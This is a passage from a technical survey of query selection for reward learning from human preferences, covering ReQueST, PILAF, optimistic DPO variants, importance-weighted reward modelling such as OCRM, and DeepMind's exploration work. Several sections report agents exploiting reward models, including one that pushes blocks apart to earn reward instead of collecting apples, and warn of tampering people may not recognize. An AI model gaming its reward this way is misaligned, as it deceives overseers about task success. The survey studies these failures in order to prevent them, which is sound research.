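| Disagreement between reward models | Settle uncertain cases | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Expose behaviour that the model overrates | The car follows the road and turns |
| Negative predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
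| Distance from labelled runs | Cover unfamiliar behaviour | The car stands still |

Simulated users marked each step as good, neutral or unsafe, although Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could be used instead.

In one test, an agent trained near a goal and then had to start from the opposite corner, close to a trap. Ordinary queries from the training environment never showed the trap, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Early on, the reward model wrongly predicted high reward for going past the goal. The search for high predicted reward produced that behaviour, and the user marked it as neutral before any agent could exploit the mistake.

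The task was easy for ReQueST because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand and set $\lambda$ to zero, which let a query place the agent anywhere on the map. When the agent was evaluated in its training environment instead, hypothetical queries did no better than real ones and sometimes did worse. Hypothetical queries help most when the agent will later face situations that its current policy doesn't reach.

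Realism mattered more in the racing game, which used images. Unconstrained searches produced clips that people could not have understood, so Reddy and colleagues started each clip from a real state and followed the world model's predictions. Removing the queries with low predicted reward hurt performance most because, without them, the clips rarely showed the car leaving the road.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a 3D arena to provide data for the world model. Someone then spent ten hours drawing curves to rate each moment of the simulated clips. The first 500 clips used random actions, and another 200 had the highest or lowest predicted reward.

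The agent's task was to eat three apples without falling off the edge. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, and all of ReQueST's falls were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for random movement. The standard agent ate all three, but only after more than 900 falls.

### Looking a tenth of a step ahead

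For language models, a forecast can start from the direction in which training has already moved the model. The methods in the rest of this section use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on people's answers without a separate reward model. DPO reverses the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty and treats any policy $\pi$ as if it were the best one for the implied reward

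$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

It then fits this reward to the answers as usual, which changes the policy directly.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, use the implied reward to tilt the current policy in two directions:

$$\pi^{+}(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)}, \qquad \pi^{-}(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\hat r(x,y)}.$$

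For half of the queries, PILAF draws one response from each tilted policy. For the other half, it draws both from the current policy.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and assigns each possible token a score called a *logit*. PILAF approximates the tilted policies by combining the logits of the current model, $h$, and the reference model, $h_{\text{ref}}$:

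$$h^{+}=(1+\beta)h-\beta h_{\text{ref}}, \qquad h^{-}=(1-\beta)h+\beta h_{\text{ref}}.$$

The policy $\pi^{+}$ goes slightly further in the direction that training has taken so far, and $\pi^{-}$ goes slightly back. Feng and colleagues set $\beta=0.1$, so each moves a tenth of the distance already travelled. If training has raised a token's probability from 50% to 88% in a choice between two tokens, $\pi^{+}$ gives it about 90% and $\pi^{-}$ about 86%. These small differences accumulate over a long response, but PILAF still extrapolates only a short way beyond the current policy.

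### Two theorems about PILAF

Raising the true objective $J$, which is the true reward minus the KL penalty, is not the same as fitting people's answers. Consider a pair with true reward difference $\Delta$ and implied difference $\hat\Delta$. On average, fitting pulls the implied difference towards the true one with strength

$$\sigma(\Delta)-\sigma(\hat\Delta)\approx\sigma'(\hat\Delta)\,(\Delta-\hat\Delta).$$

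$J$ rises fastest when the pull on pairs from the current policy is proportional to $\Delta-\hat\Delta$, without the factor $\sigma'$. That factor is small when the implied rewards differ a lot, so fitting gives such pairs too little weight.

PILAF compensates by drawing them more often. In the theoretical version, mixing the tilted and untilted pairs multiplies a pair's usual frequency by a number proportional to

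$$1+\tfrac12\left(e^{\hat\Delta}+e^{-\hat\Delta}\right)=\frac{1}{2\sigma'(\hat\Delta)}.$$

This cancels $\sigma'$, so the gradient-alignment theorem shows that fitting the answers changes the model in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, apart from an error that depends on the square of $\Delta-\hat\Delta$. The alignment is weakest when the implied reward is badly wrong, as it would be for a response that exploits that reward. The theorem also covers only the next step from the current policy, not where training will end.

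The theoretical version uses tilted pairs at least half the time, and more often for prompts whose responses vary more in implied reward. The practical version uses them half the time for every prompt to avoid estimating the right share for each one, so the cancellation is only approximate.

The covariance theorem concerns errors in the fitted parameters. Near the best policy, an error $e$ in a direction where $J$ has curvature $h$ lowers $J$ by $\tfrac12 he^2$. With $n$ answers from the theoretical version, the average of $e^2$ is at most about $1/(nh)$, ignoring constants. The parameters that affect $J$ most are therefore estimated most precisely, and errors in $d$ parameters together lower $J$ by at most about $d/n$ on average. This resembles V-optimality with the best policy as the target.

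The covariance takes this form only if the policy that generates the responses is already close to the best one. The limit is also not very informative about models of realistic size, because an 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the number of answers anyone could collect.

### What PILAF achieved

Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be helpful and harmless, and used another reward model as the annotator. In iterative training, they collected a large batch of answers before each round. They compared methods in the second round because the current and reference models are identical in the first round, so the tilts vanish. In online training, they collected new answers at every step.

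| Source of each pair | Iterative: reward | KL | $J$ | Online: reward | KL | $J$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current model | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight by implied reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Current and reference models | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

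The −8.96 is probably an error, because the reward and KL in that row give −8.07, but the method comes last either way.

PILAF had the highest $J$ in both settings. In iterative training, its $J$ was 1.38 higher than that of drawing both responses from the current model, with 0.36 of the gain coming from higher reward and 1.02 from staying closer to the reference model. In online training, the gain was 0.69, of which only 0.08 came from higher reward. PILAF's main benefit was therefore reaching a similar reward while staying closer to the reference model. The table gives one result per method with no spread across runs, so it is unclear how reliable the smaller gaps are.

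PILAF uses 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary sampling to generate each pair, but no more annotation. In iterative training, it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Feng and colleagues also tested it starting from a model that had overfitted old data. Ordinary sampling moved that model further and further from the reference model with diminishing gains, while PILAF ended with higher reward and much lower KL.

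### Optimism about responses nobody has judged

PILAF rarely produces a response that is unlikely under both the current and the reference model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that rarely sampling such responses can be a serious problem for online DPO with pairs from the current model. In their two-response task, with constant probability, every policy that training produces stays at least 1/8 below the best value of $J$ for up to $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. With one comparison per round, that is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$ but six at $\beta=0.05$, so the result matters mainly when developers use a small $\beta$.

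Three methods from 2024 address this with *optimism*. Among reward functions that fit people's answers about equally well, they favour those under which the best policy would earn a high reward. The policy then tries responses that such a reward function scores highly, and if those responses are not good, people's answers lower their scores.

For a reward function $r$, the highest achievable value of the KL-penalized objective on a prompt is

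$$V_r=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right],$$

and the policy $\pi_r$ that achieves it satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=r(y)-V_r.$$

If a response's reward stays the same, lowering its probability therefore means a higher $V_r$. Lowering it in effect assumes that some other response is better. In XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, each query compares a response from the current policy with a response $\tilde y$ from the reference model. XPO adds $\alpha\log\pi(\tilde y)$ to the DPO loss for every $\tilde y$, so minimizing the loss makes these responses less likely unless people's answers favour them.

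*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) introduced SELM, which also adds an optimism term to reward fitting and then rewrites the reward in terms of the language model. The third method is value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO).

Xie and colleagues proved that the number of rounds XPO needs depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover all the policies, not on how well the reference model covers them. In their two-response example, the coefficient that measures this coverage is at most 2. They contrast this result with VPO, whose bound applies only to a simpler linear setting and grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, and with SELM, which has no bound on the number of samples.

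XPO's experimental results were less decisive. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model, XPO scored 29.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3% and 24.9% for the same training without the bonus. Changing the random seed alone can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points, so both gains could be due to chance. SELM consistently improved results on AlpacaEval 2 and other benchmarks with two starting models, and it required little extra computation.

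*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that the bonus used by SELM and VPO can fail to produce optimism, both with the KL penalty and with a wider family of penalties. It proposes a condition on the bonus's derivatives that ensures the bonus pushes the policy towards uncertain responses, without having to measure the uncertainty.

A bonus might fail because, by the formula for $V_r$, raising one response's reward increases $V_r$ at a rate equal to that response's current probability. If the policy gives an untried response 0.1% of the time, the bonus barely affects it at first and mostly raises the scores of common responses. XPO has a similar difficulty. Its theory assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, but Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the optimism term makes the loss harder to minimize, especially at small $\beta$.

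The PILAF experiments also tested XPO, which was the method that compared the current and reference models. XPO had the lowest reward in both settings, and it came second on $J$ in iterative training because it had the lowest KL. But the theorem about online DPO requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.087, and these experiments used 0.1, so they did not test the conditions in which optimism should help most.

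### When the world model is wrong

Small errors in a world model add up over a run. If its next-state probabilities are off by a total of 0.01 at each step, the predicted return of a 20-step run could be off by as much as 20% of the maximum return, according to a bound that Pace and colleagues use. A candidate policy may look excellent only because the world model lets it do something impossible.

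The answers can still be correct. If a clip shows a robot walking through a wall to reach its charger, people can accurately judge the states they see, but their answer won't help because the robot can never walk through walls. Blurred or incoherent clips are worse, since people may misjudge them.

Pessimism about dynamics reduces this waste by keeping candidates close to what the records show, but it also excludes good behaviour that the records lack. When real interaction is safe, it is better to run the candidates and retrain the world model on the results, as PbOP does. When it isn't, people can collect more careful demonstrations. Rahtz and colleagues found that leaving unsafe runs out of the world model's data didn't significantly change the final agent's safety.

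### Forecasts that confirm themselves

A forecast based on reward models inherits their mistakes. If an early wrong answer gives a robot's best route a low score, the candidates may all avoid that route, as the current policy would, and then no later query will reveal the mistake.

Using several reward models protects against this only if their errors differ. If each of five models has an independent 20% chance of ranking the best route first, all five miss it 33% of the time. If they make the same errors, all five miss it 80% of the time.

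Some queries should therefore not depend on the forecast. ReQueST's search for unfamiliar runs does not use predicted reward, though it can waste queries on runs where the car stays parked. XPO always takes one response in each pair from the reference model. Xie and colleagues found that taking both responses from the current policy can stop exploration at small $\beta$, even when the reference model covers good responses well. A designer could also repeat a few old queries that ruled out a whole group of candidates, because wrong answers to those queries do the most damage.

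### Exploits that the forecast misses

Searching for high predicted reward finds exploits only if the search is at least as thorough as later training. A candidate policy trained for a few minutes may miss an exploit that the final policy finds after a week. PILAF has the same limitation. Its small extrapolation can reveal that answers are getting slightly too long, but it can't reveal a completely different way to earn a high score.

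The simplest remedy is to repeat the forecast during training and stop each stage before the policy moves far beyond the behaviour people have judged. A designer can also optimize some candidates harder than the real policy, so that people see likely exploits before training reaches them.

People must also recognize an exploit when they see it. In another test by Rahtz and colleagues, the distance between two blocks determined a standard agent's reward, and the agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. ReQueST avoided this, but the contractors had instructions to give low scores near the blocks, so the designers already knew about the exploit. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways that people can't recognize, and that overseeing them will require better methods.

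### The cost of looking ahead

Each forecast takes computing time. Updating five candidate policies before each of 225 queries would require 1,125 rounds of policy training. Updating them once per batch of 100 queries requires only three updates, or 15 rounds, but the later queries in each batch rely on an older forecast.

Pace and colleagues also saved time on HalfCheetah by continuing to train existing policies for only 20 steps after each batch. All their experiments together took less than 72 hours on modest hardware. Such short updates reduce the compute needed to produce candidates, but they also limit how far ahead each forecast can reach.

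The world model can require more human time than the queries do. In the 3D experiment, it took about 160 of the 170 hours, enough time for about 144,000 ordinary queries at four seconds per comparison. That time is poorly spent if mistakes are harmless and the policy can practise freely. A world model makes more sense when a single fall could destroy a robot, or when the same model can serve many tasks, as Reddy and colleagues suggest.

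## Reweighting old comparisons toward the new policy

Queries about predicted behaviour require new answers from people. If the labelling budget has run out, a designer can instead give old comparisons more weight in the loss when they cover behaviour that the new policy often produces, and less when they cover behaviour it no longer produces.

### The weight of a pair

Let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the distribution that produced the labelled data and $p_{\text{new}}$ the one on which the reward model should be accurate. For any loss $\ell$,

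$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{new}}}[\ell(z)]=\sum_z p_{\text{old}}(z)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(z)}{p_{\text{old}}(z)}\,\ell(z)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{old}}}[w(z)\,\ell(z)].$$

The ratio $w$ is the *importance weight*. The weighted loss on old data is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new behaviour, as long as everything the new policy can produce had some chance of appearing in the old data.

A language-model comparison consists of a prompt $x$, two responses drawn independently from the model, and an annotator's answer. The prompts and the annotators stay the same when the policy changes, so their probabilities cancel. This leaves the product of the two responses' probability ratios:

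$$w=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model that wrote the responses and $\pi$ is the current policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to give one response and half as likely to give the other, the pair's weight is 1.5. If it is ten times as likely to give each response, the weight is 100.

For a robot, a segment's weight is the product of the ratios for all its actions and the ratio of how often the two policies reach its first state. The designer has to estimate this last ratio. If each of 50 actions is 10% more likely under the new policy, the actions alone give the segment a weight of 117. A pair of such segments has a weight of about 14,000.

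### Scarce labels and misspecified models

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when these weights help. In large samples, they are best if the model is *misspecified*, meaning no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth. If the model is correct, equal weights are best. With moderate data, the best choice is between these weights and equal ones.

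*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains why a correct model needs no weights. For any single comparison, the true answer probabilities give the lowest expected loss. A correct model can match those probabilities on every comparison at once, so the same parameters are best for every distribution of comparisons. Weighting doesn't change the best parameters, but it makes the estimate noisier because a few answers can dominate it.

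Suppose people prefer longer responses up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that. The true reward rises by 1 from 100 to 200 words and falls by 1 from 200 to 300. Of 1,000 old comparisons, 900 pair a 100-word response with a 200-word one, and 100 pair a 200-word response with a 300-word one. The new policy writes longer responses, so only 10% of comparisons between its responses would be of the first kind and 90% would be of the second.

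A reward model with a single slope for length can't fit both short and long responses. With equal weights, its predicted reward rises by 0.78 for each extra 100 words. Importance weights of 1/9 and 9 reverse the slope to −0.78, which is much better guidance for a policy that already writes too much. But the weighted model is wrong about short responses, so the designer would have to recalculate the weights as the policy's responses got shorter.

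A reward model with a separate slope for each range can represent the truth, and weighting changes neither slope because it multiplies every term in a group by the same number. The slope for long responses still depends on only 100 answers and has a standard error of 0.23, compared with 0.08 for short ones. Only more comparisons of long responses would make the slope for long responses more precise.

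Future behaviour therefore matters for two reasons. When labels are scarce, even a correctly specified reward model makes large random errors on behaviour that people have rarely judged, and reweighting can't fix them. A misspecified model makes the wrong trade-offs in fitting the data even with unlimited labels, but reweighting can improve those trade-offs.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended both halves of this result to limited data. For a broad class of correct models, they proved that the error of an unweighted fit on the target distribution is proportional to

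$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\left(M_{\text{new}}M_{\text{old}}^{-1}\right)}{n},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms, where $M_{\text{old}}$ and $M_{\text{new}}$ are the average Fisher information per comparison under the two distributions. No other method can do better by more than a constant factor. For reward models, this is essentially the V-optimality criterion, so the error depends on which pairs people judged. They also proved that, for some misspecified models, an unweighted fit converges to the wrong answer while a weighted fit converges to the right one.

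Researchers disagree about which case describes large neural networks. Ge and colleagues argue that such models are flexible enough to be approximately correct. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves that even very flexible models can need weights if they cannot represent the truth. The paper also cites an experiment in which weighting affected a neural network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the training examples. Developers often train reward models for only one pass through the data, so weighting may still affect them.

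### How many comparisons remain

Uneven weights leave fewer answers with any real influence. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{\bar w^{\,2}}{\overline{w^2}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\bar w$ is their average weight and $\overline{w^2}$ is the average of the squared weights. $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest.

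Suppose behaviour is a single number. The old policy draws it from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the new policy draws it from the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. The KL divergence between them is 2. The weight of a value $z$ is $e^{2z-2}$, and its average square under the old policy is $e^4\approx 55$. In large samples, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about $n$ divided by this average, so 10,000 single values give an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of about 183.

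A pair's weight is the product of two such weights, so its average square is $e^8\approx 2{,}981$, and 10,000 old pairs have an effective sample size of about three. Similarly, both values exceed 2 in a quarter of the new policy's pairs, but in only about five of the 10,000 old ones. An $n_{\text{eff}}$ calculated from the 10,000 pairs themselves will usually be much larger, because the rare pairs with the biggest weights are missing from the data.

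A common remedy is to *flatten* the weights by raising them to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In this example, flattening moves the centre of the weighted data only a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the new policy:

| $\eta$ | Centre of the weighted data | Effective number of pairs, out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,353 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 6,065 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

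Language models usually move much further than a KL divergence of 2. In the PILAF experiments, the smallest final divergence was about 12. Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis showed in 2018 that importance sampling typically needs about $e^{\text{KL}}$ samples. Each comparison contains two responses, which doubles the divergence to about 24, so unflattened weights would need tens of billions of comparisons.

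No weighting scheme can provide judgements about behaviour that people never saw. If a policy learns to end every answer with a compliment and no labelled response does so, the weighted loss has no term that reflects what people think of these compliments. This is true even though the ratio used for weighting is always defined, since a language model gives every possible response some probability.

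### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weights to language models in Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). Let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the parameters that minimize the reward model's expected loss on pairs from the starting model, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ those that minimize it on pairs from the current policy. Collecting more pairs from the starting model brings the fitted parameters closer to $\theta_{\text{old}}$. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ differs from $\theta_{\text{new}}$, even unlimited data from the starting model leaves the reward model worse than it could be on the current policy's behaviour, and it generally pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

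The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified, which Ackermann and colleagues assume is usually the case. If the model were correctly specified, the same parameters would minimize both losses.

OCRM repeats these steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward model until it has generated 100,000 responses.
2. Calculate each labelled pair's weight under the new policy.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same answers with these weights.
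4. Measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and reset the value function.

For the weighted fit $\tilde\theta$ on $N$ comparisons, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\tilde\theta)-L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{new}})\;\le\; W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right).$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on the current policy's pairs, $W$ is the largest possible weight, and $C$ is the largest possible loss. The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model can fit random answers, and it typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. If the largest weight is ten times as big, getting the same bound therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons.

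Raw weights make this bound useless for long responses. If each of 100 tokens is 20% more likely under the new policy, the response's ratio is about 80 million, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about $7\times10^{15}$. The language-model experiments therefore used

$$w'=\left(\frac{w}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)w}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad \eta=0.001.$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so the final weight can't exceed $10^{0.001}\approx1.002$. A pair that the new policy is a trillion times less likely to produce still has a weight of 0.97. These weights are almost equal, so they barely change the reward model's target, and the guarantee of convergence to $\theta_{\text{new}}$ no longer applies.

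### WPO and RLP

Ackermann and colleagues compared OCRM with two other methods for adapting to the new policy without new human labels. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights each pair in the DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities for the two responses, without dividing by the old model's. It averages over tokens so that long responses don't get tiny weights. It also adjusts for how confident the policy is, so that the policy's own responses get weights near 1.

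WPO weights comparisons by the new policy's probabilities without dividing by the old model's, so the weighted data still depend on how often the old model gave each response. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The old model gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, while the new policy gives each half the time. WPO's weights are then equal, and the first response still makes up 80% of the weighted data. Dividing by the old probabilities would bring it down to half. However, WPO works even when the old probabilities are unknown, as with datasets that mix responses from many models.

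With five random seeds, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding the policy's own responses to the training data made a larger difference, raising the Mistral model's win rate with ordinary DPO from 20.6% to 37.9%.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) retrains the reward model on the policy's own responses. The better of the two versions of its method, RLP, generates ten responses to each prompt and groups them by meaning. If one group is large enough, RLP labels that group's highest-scoring response as better than a random response from another group. It then trains the policy again from the starting model.

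The labels are based on the assumption that the most common meaning is the best one. If the policy repeats the same factual mistake in eight of its ten responses, RLP will teach the reward model to prefer the mistake. In the original tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the win rate, as judged by humans, from 55.1% to 57.4%.

### Results for summarization and chat

Ackermann and colleagues had a starting model write 278,496 pairs of responses, and a large gold reward model labeled the better one in each pair. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model scored above the dataset's reference responses. PPO is a standard on-policy algorithm, used here with a fixed reward model. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they used GRPO, a related algorithm, instead of PPO.

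| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 17.8 ± 4.5 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| WPO | 47.0 ± 2.2 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| PPO or GRPO | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
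| RLP | 57.1 ± 9.7 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6 ± 1.7 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

Results reported with a spread come from three random seeds, and the others come from one. On summaries with the smallest model, three-stage OCRM beat PPO by 10.7 points, a clear advantage given the standard error of about 1.8. Its lead in chat was only two to four points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as annotator and judge, OCRM won 70.4% of comparisons, compared with 57.0% for PPO. Retraining the reward model twice increased the total running time by about 19%.

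WPO did better than DPO in three of the six columns and worse in the other three. RLP did worse than PPO in three of four, but Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of RLP because they found no public code. They also trained it on fewer responses than PPO.

OCRM's success doesn't show that the weights helped, because the method also changes the KL penalty and resets the value function. A separate single-seed test measured these changes:

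| Version | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with a reset value function | 60.0 |
| PPO with the new KL penalty | 67.5 |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6 |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7 |

The new KL penalty alone accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gain from three-stage OCRM. The rest could come from retraining the reward model, even without weights. A newly trained model may make different mistakes, so the policy may no longer earn reward by exploiting the old model's flaws. The ablation doesn't include a version retrained with equal weights, which would separate the effect of retraining from that of weighting. When Ackermann and colleagues varied $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.03, win rates stayed between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend.

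The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions, which used raw weights. The true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, so it could be accurate in just one area at a time. Standard training improved the policy at first and then made it worse, while OCRM came close to the best result in three rounds. Shimodaira's theory predicts a benefit in this situation because the model is too simple and plenty of old data lie near the new policy.

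### Planning the weights before asking

Weights cause less trouble if the designer plans for them before collecting labels. Suppose half of 10,000 pairs come from the old policy and half from a forecast of the new one. Each pair's weight is its probability under the forecast divided by the average of its probabilities under the forecast and the old policy, so it can't exceed 2. If the forecast is right, the effective sample size is at least 5,000 pairs, compared with three after reweighting old pairs in the bell-curve example.

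Masashi Sugiyama's 2006 method of active learning for regression chooses where to collect labels on the assumption that the model will then be fitted with weights. It allows for a model that is only approximately correct. *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), presents a method that processes examples one at a time and queries each label with a probability $a$ that depends on how informative the label might be. Each queried label gets a weight of $1/a$. An example with a 10% chance of selection gets a weight of 10 when chosen and 0 otherwise, so its average weight is 1. The selection rule can therefore favour informative examples without biasing the loss.

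For preferences, a designer could draw pairs from the old policy, query each with probability $a$, and weight each queried pair by $w/a$ to target the new policy. Keeping $a$ above some minimum would limit how much dividing by $a$ increases the weights, though $w$ could still be large.

Standard disagreement sampling doesn't allow reweighting toward the new policy because it always takes the pairs on which the reward models disagree most. Pairs they agree on are almost never selected, so the data contain few or none to reweight. The designer would have to choose pairs at random, with a higher probability for those with more disagreement.

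PEBBLE can choose queries by disagreement but weights all answers equally, and OCRM reweights the answers but doesn't choose its pairs actively, so neither paper's experiments test the full approach. A direct test would use the same randomized selection rule twice, once with equal weights and once with the correction. The correction should help most with a simple reward model, and repeating the test with a larger one would show whether the benefit lasts as misspecification shrinks.

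### Labels from the policy's own progress

Another approach creates new comparisons without new human labels. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) samples several responses to a prompt and uses the current reward model to pick the best and worst, which become a new training pair. This improved the reward model about as much as adding a similar amount of human preference data.

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead use the policy's training history. After each policy update, they label the new policy's response to a prompt as better than the old policy's. They discard pairs where the current reward model scores the old response much higher, and mix in some comparisons labelled by the original reward model.

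An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Repeated DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, even though it used more prompts to train the policy. The reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%.

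The labels are correct only while training really improves the policy. Once the policy is overoptimized, Mutual-Taught would label worse responses as better and reinforce the reward model flaw that the policy was exploiting. The method checks that each new policy beats the previous one, but it uses the same reward model for the comparison, so the check can miss the flaw.

### Keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour

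A designer can also avoid the problem by never using the learned model to score new behaviour. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots. It learns an *advantage function* $A$ from people's comparisons, which estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded segments, weighting each segment $\tau$ by $e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$.

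These weights favour good behaviour and do not correct for a changed policy. Taranovic and colleagues designed PAWS for a different problem, which is that people compare whole segments but most methods use the learned model to score single steps, even though the comparisons don't determine those scores. PAWS scores only whole segments. Across ten robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons, it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 63–67% for versions that scored single steps and 57% for plain imitation of all the data.

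PAWS also lets the designer set the effective sample size as a share of the data, and adjusts $\lambda$ to match. In tests on three of the tasks with 500 comparisons, the best share was 10%. With 50, a much larger share worked better, since 10% would leave the policy learning from the equivalent of only five comparisons. Because PAWS learns by imitation, it can't discover behaviour much better than the best in its records.

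## Query selection for language models

Most developers of language models can collect new comparisons instead of relying on old ones. A model writes new responses in seconds, and people or a judge model can compare them. The developer decides which prompts to use, which two responses to show for each prompt, and how far to train before collecting more labels.

### Fixed prompts and changing conversations

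In single-turn chat, training changes the policy's responses but not the frequency $\rho(x)$ of each prompt $x$. The developer therefore knows which prompts the optimized policy will receive and has to forecast only how its responses will change.

In a longer conversation, the policy also influences the prompts. Let $h_t$ be the conversation up to the user's message $x_t$, and let $P$ describe how users reply. The probability of reaching $h_T$ is

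$$\rho(x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\pi(y_t\mid h_t)\,P(x_{t+1}\mid h_t,y_t),$$

and training changes every factor $\pi$. Agent tasks work the same way, with tools and files in place of the user. Suppose a coding agent has to complete ten steps and succeeds at each with probability 0.7. It reaches the tenth step in 4% of its runs. If training raises the probability to 0.95, it reaches the tenth step in 63% of them. A thousand labelled runs of the old agent would show that step only about 40 times.

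In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained the models behind Meta's chat characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and measured the effect of training on outdated conversations. Starting from the same model, they ran reinforcement learning once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, the model trained on recent conversations had 10.6% higher engagement depth, which measures how much people use the product if they use it at all. The test varied the training conversations, not the pairs that people labelled, but it shows that the states a policy reaches can matter in chat too.

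The selection experiments below all compare single responses to given prompts, so they don't test how well a method copes with changing conversations.

### Choosing pairs in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 preference labels. It did as well as a model trained by a standard method with 200,000 labels.

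Their method works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the winner of each pair.
3. For each prompt, the program sends the annotator the pair with the highest variance in these predictions.
4. The program updates the reward models with the 64 answers, then updates the policy.

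Step 3 uses the same disagreement score that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. The ensemble size is different, and so is the pool, which contains only fresh responses from the current policy.

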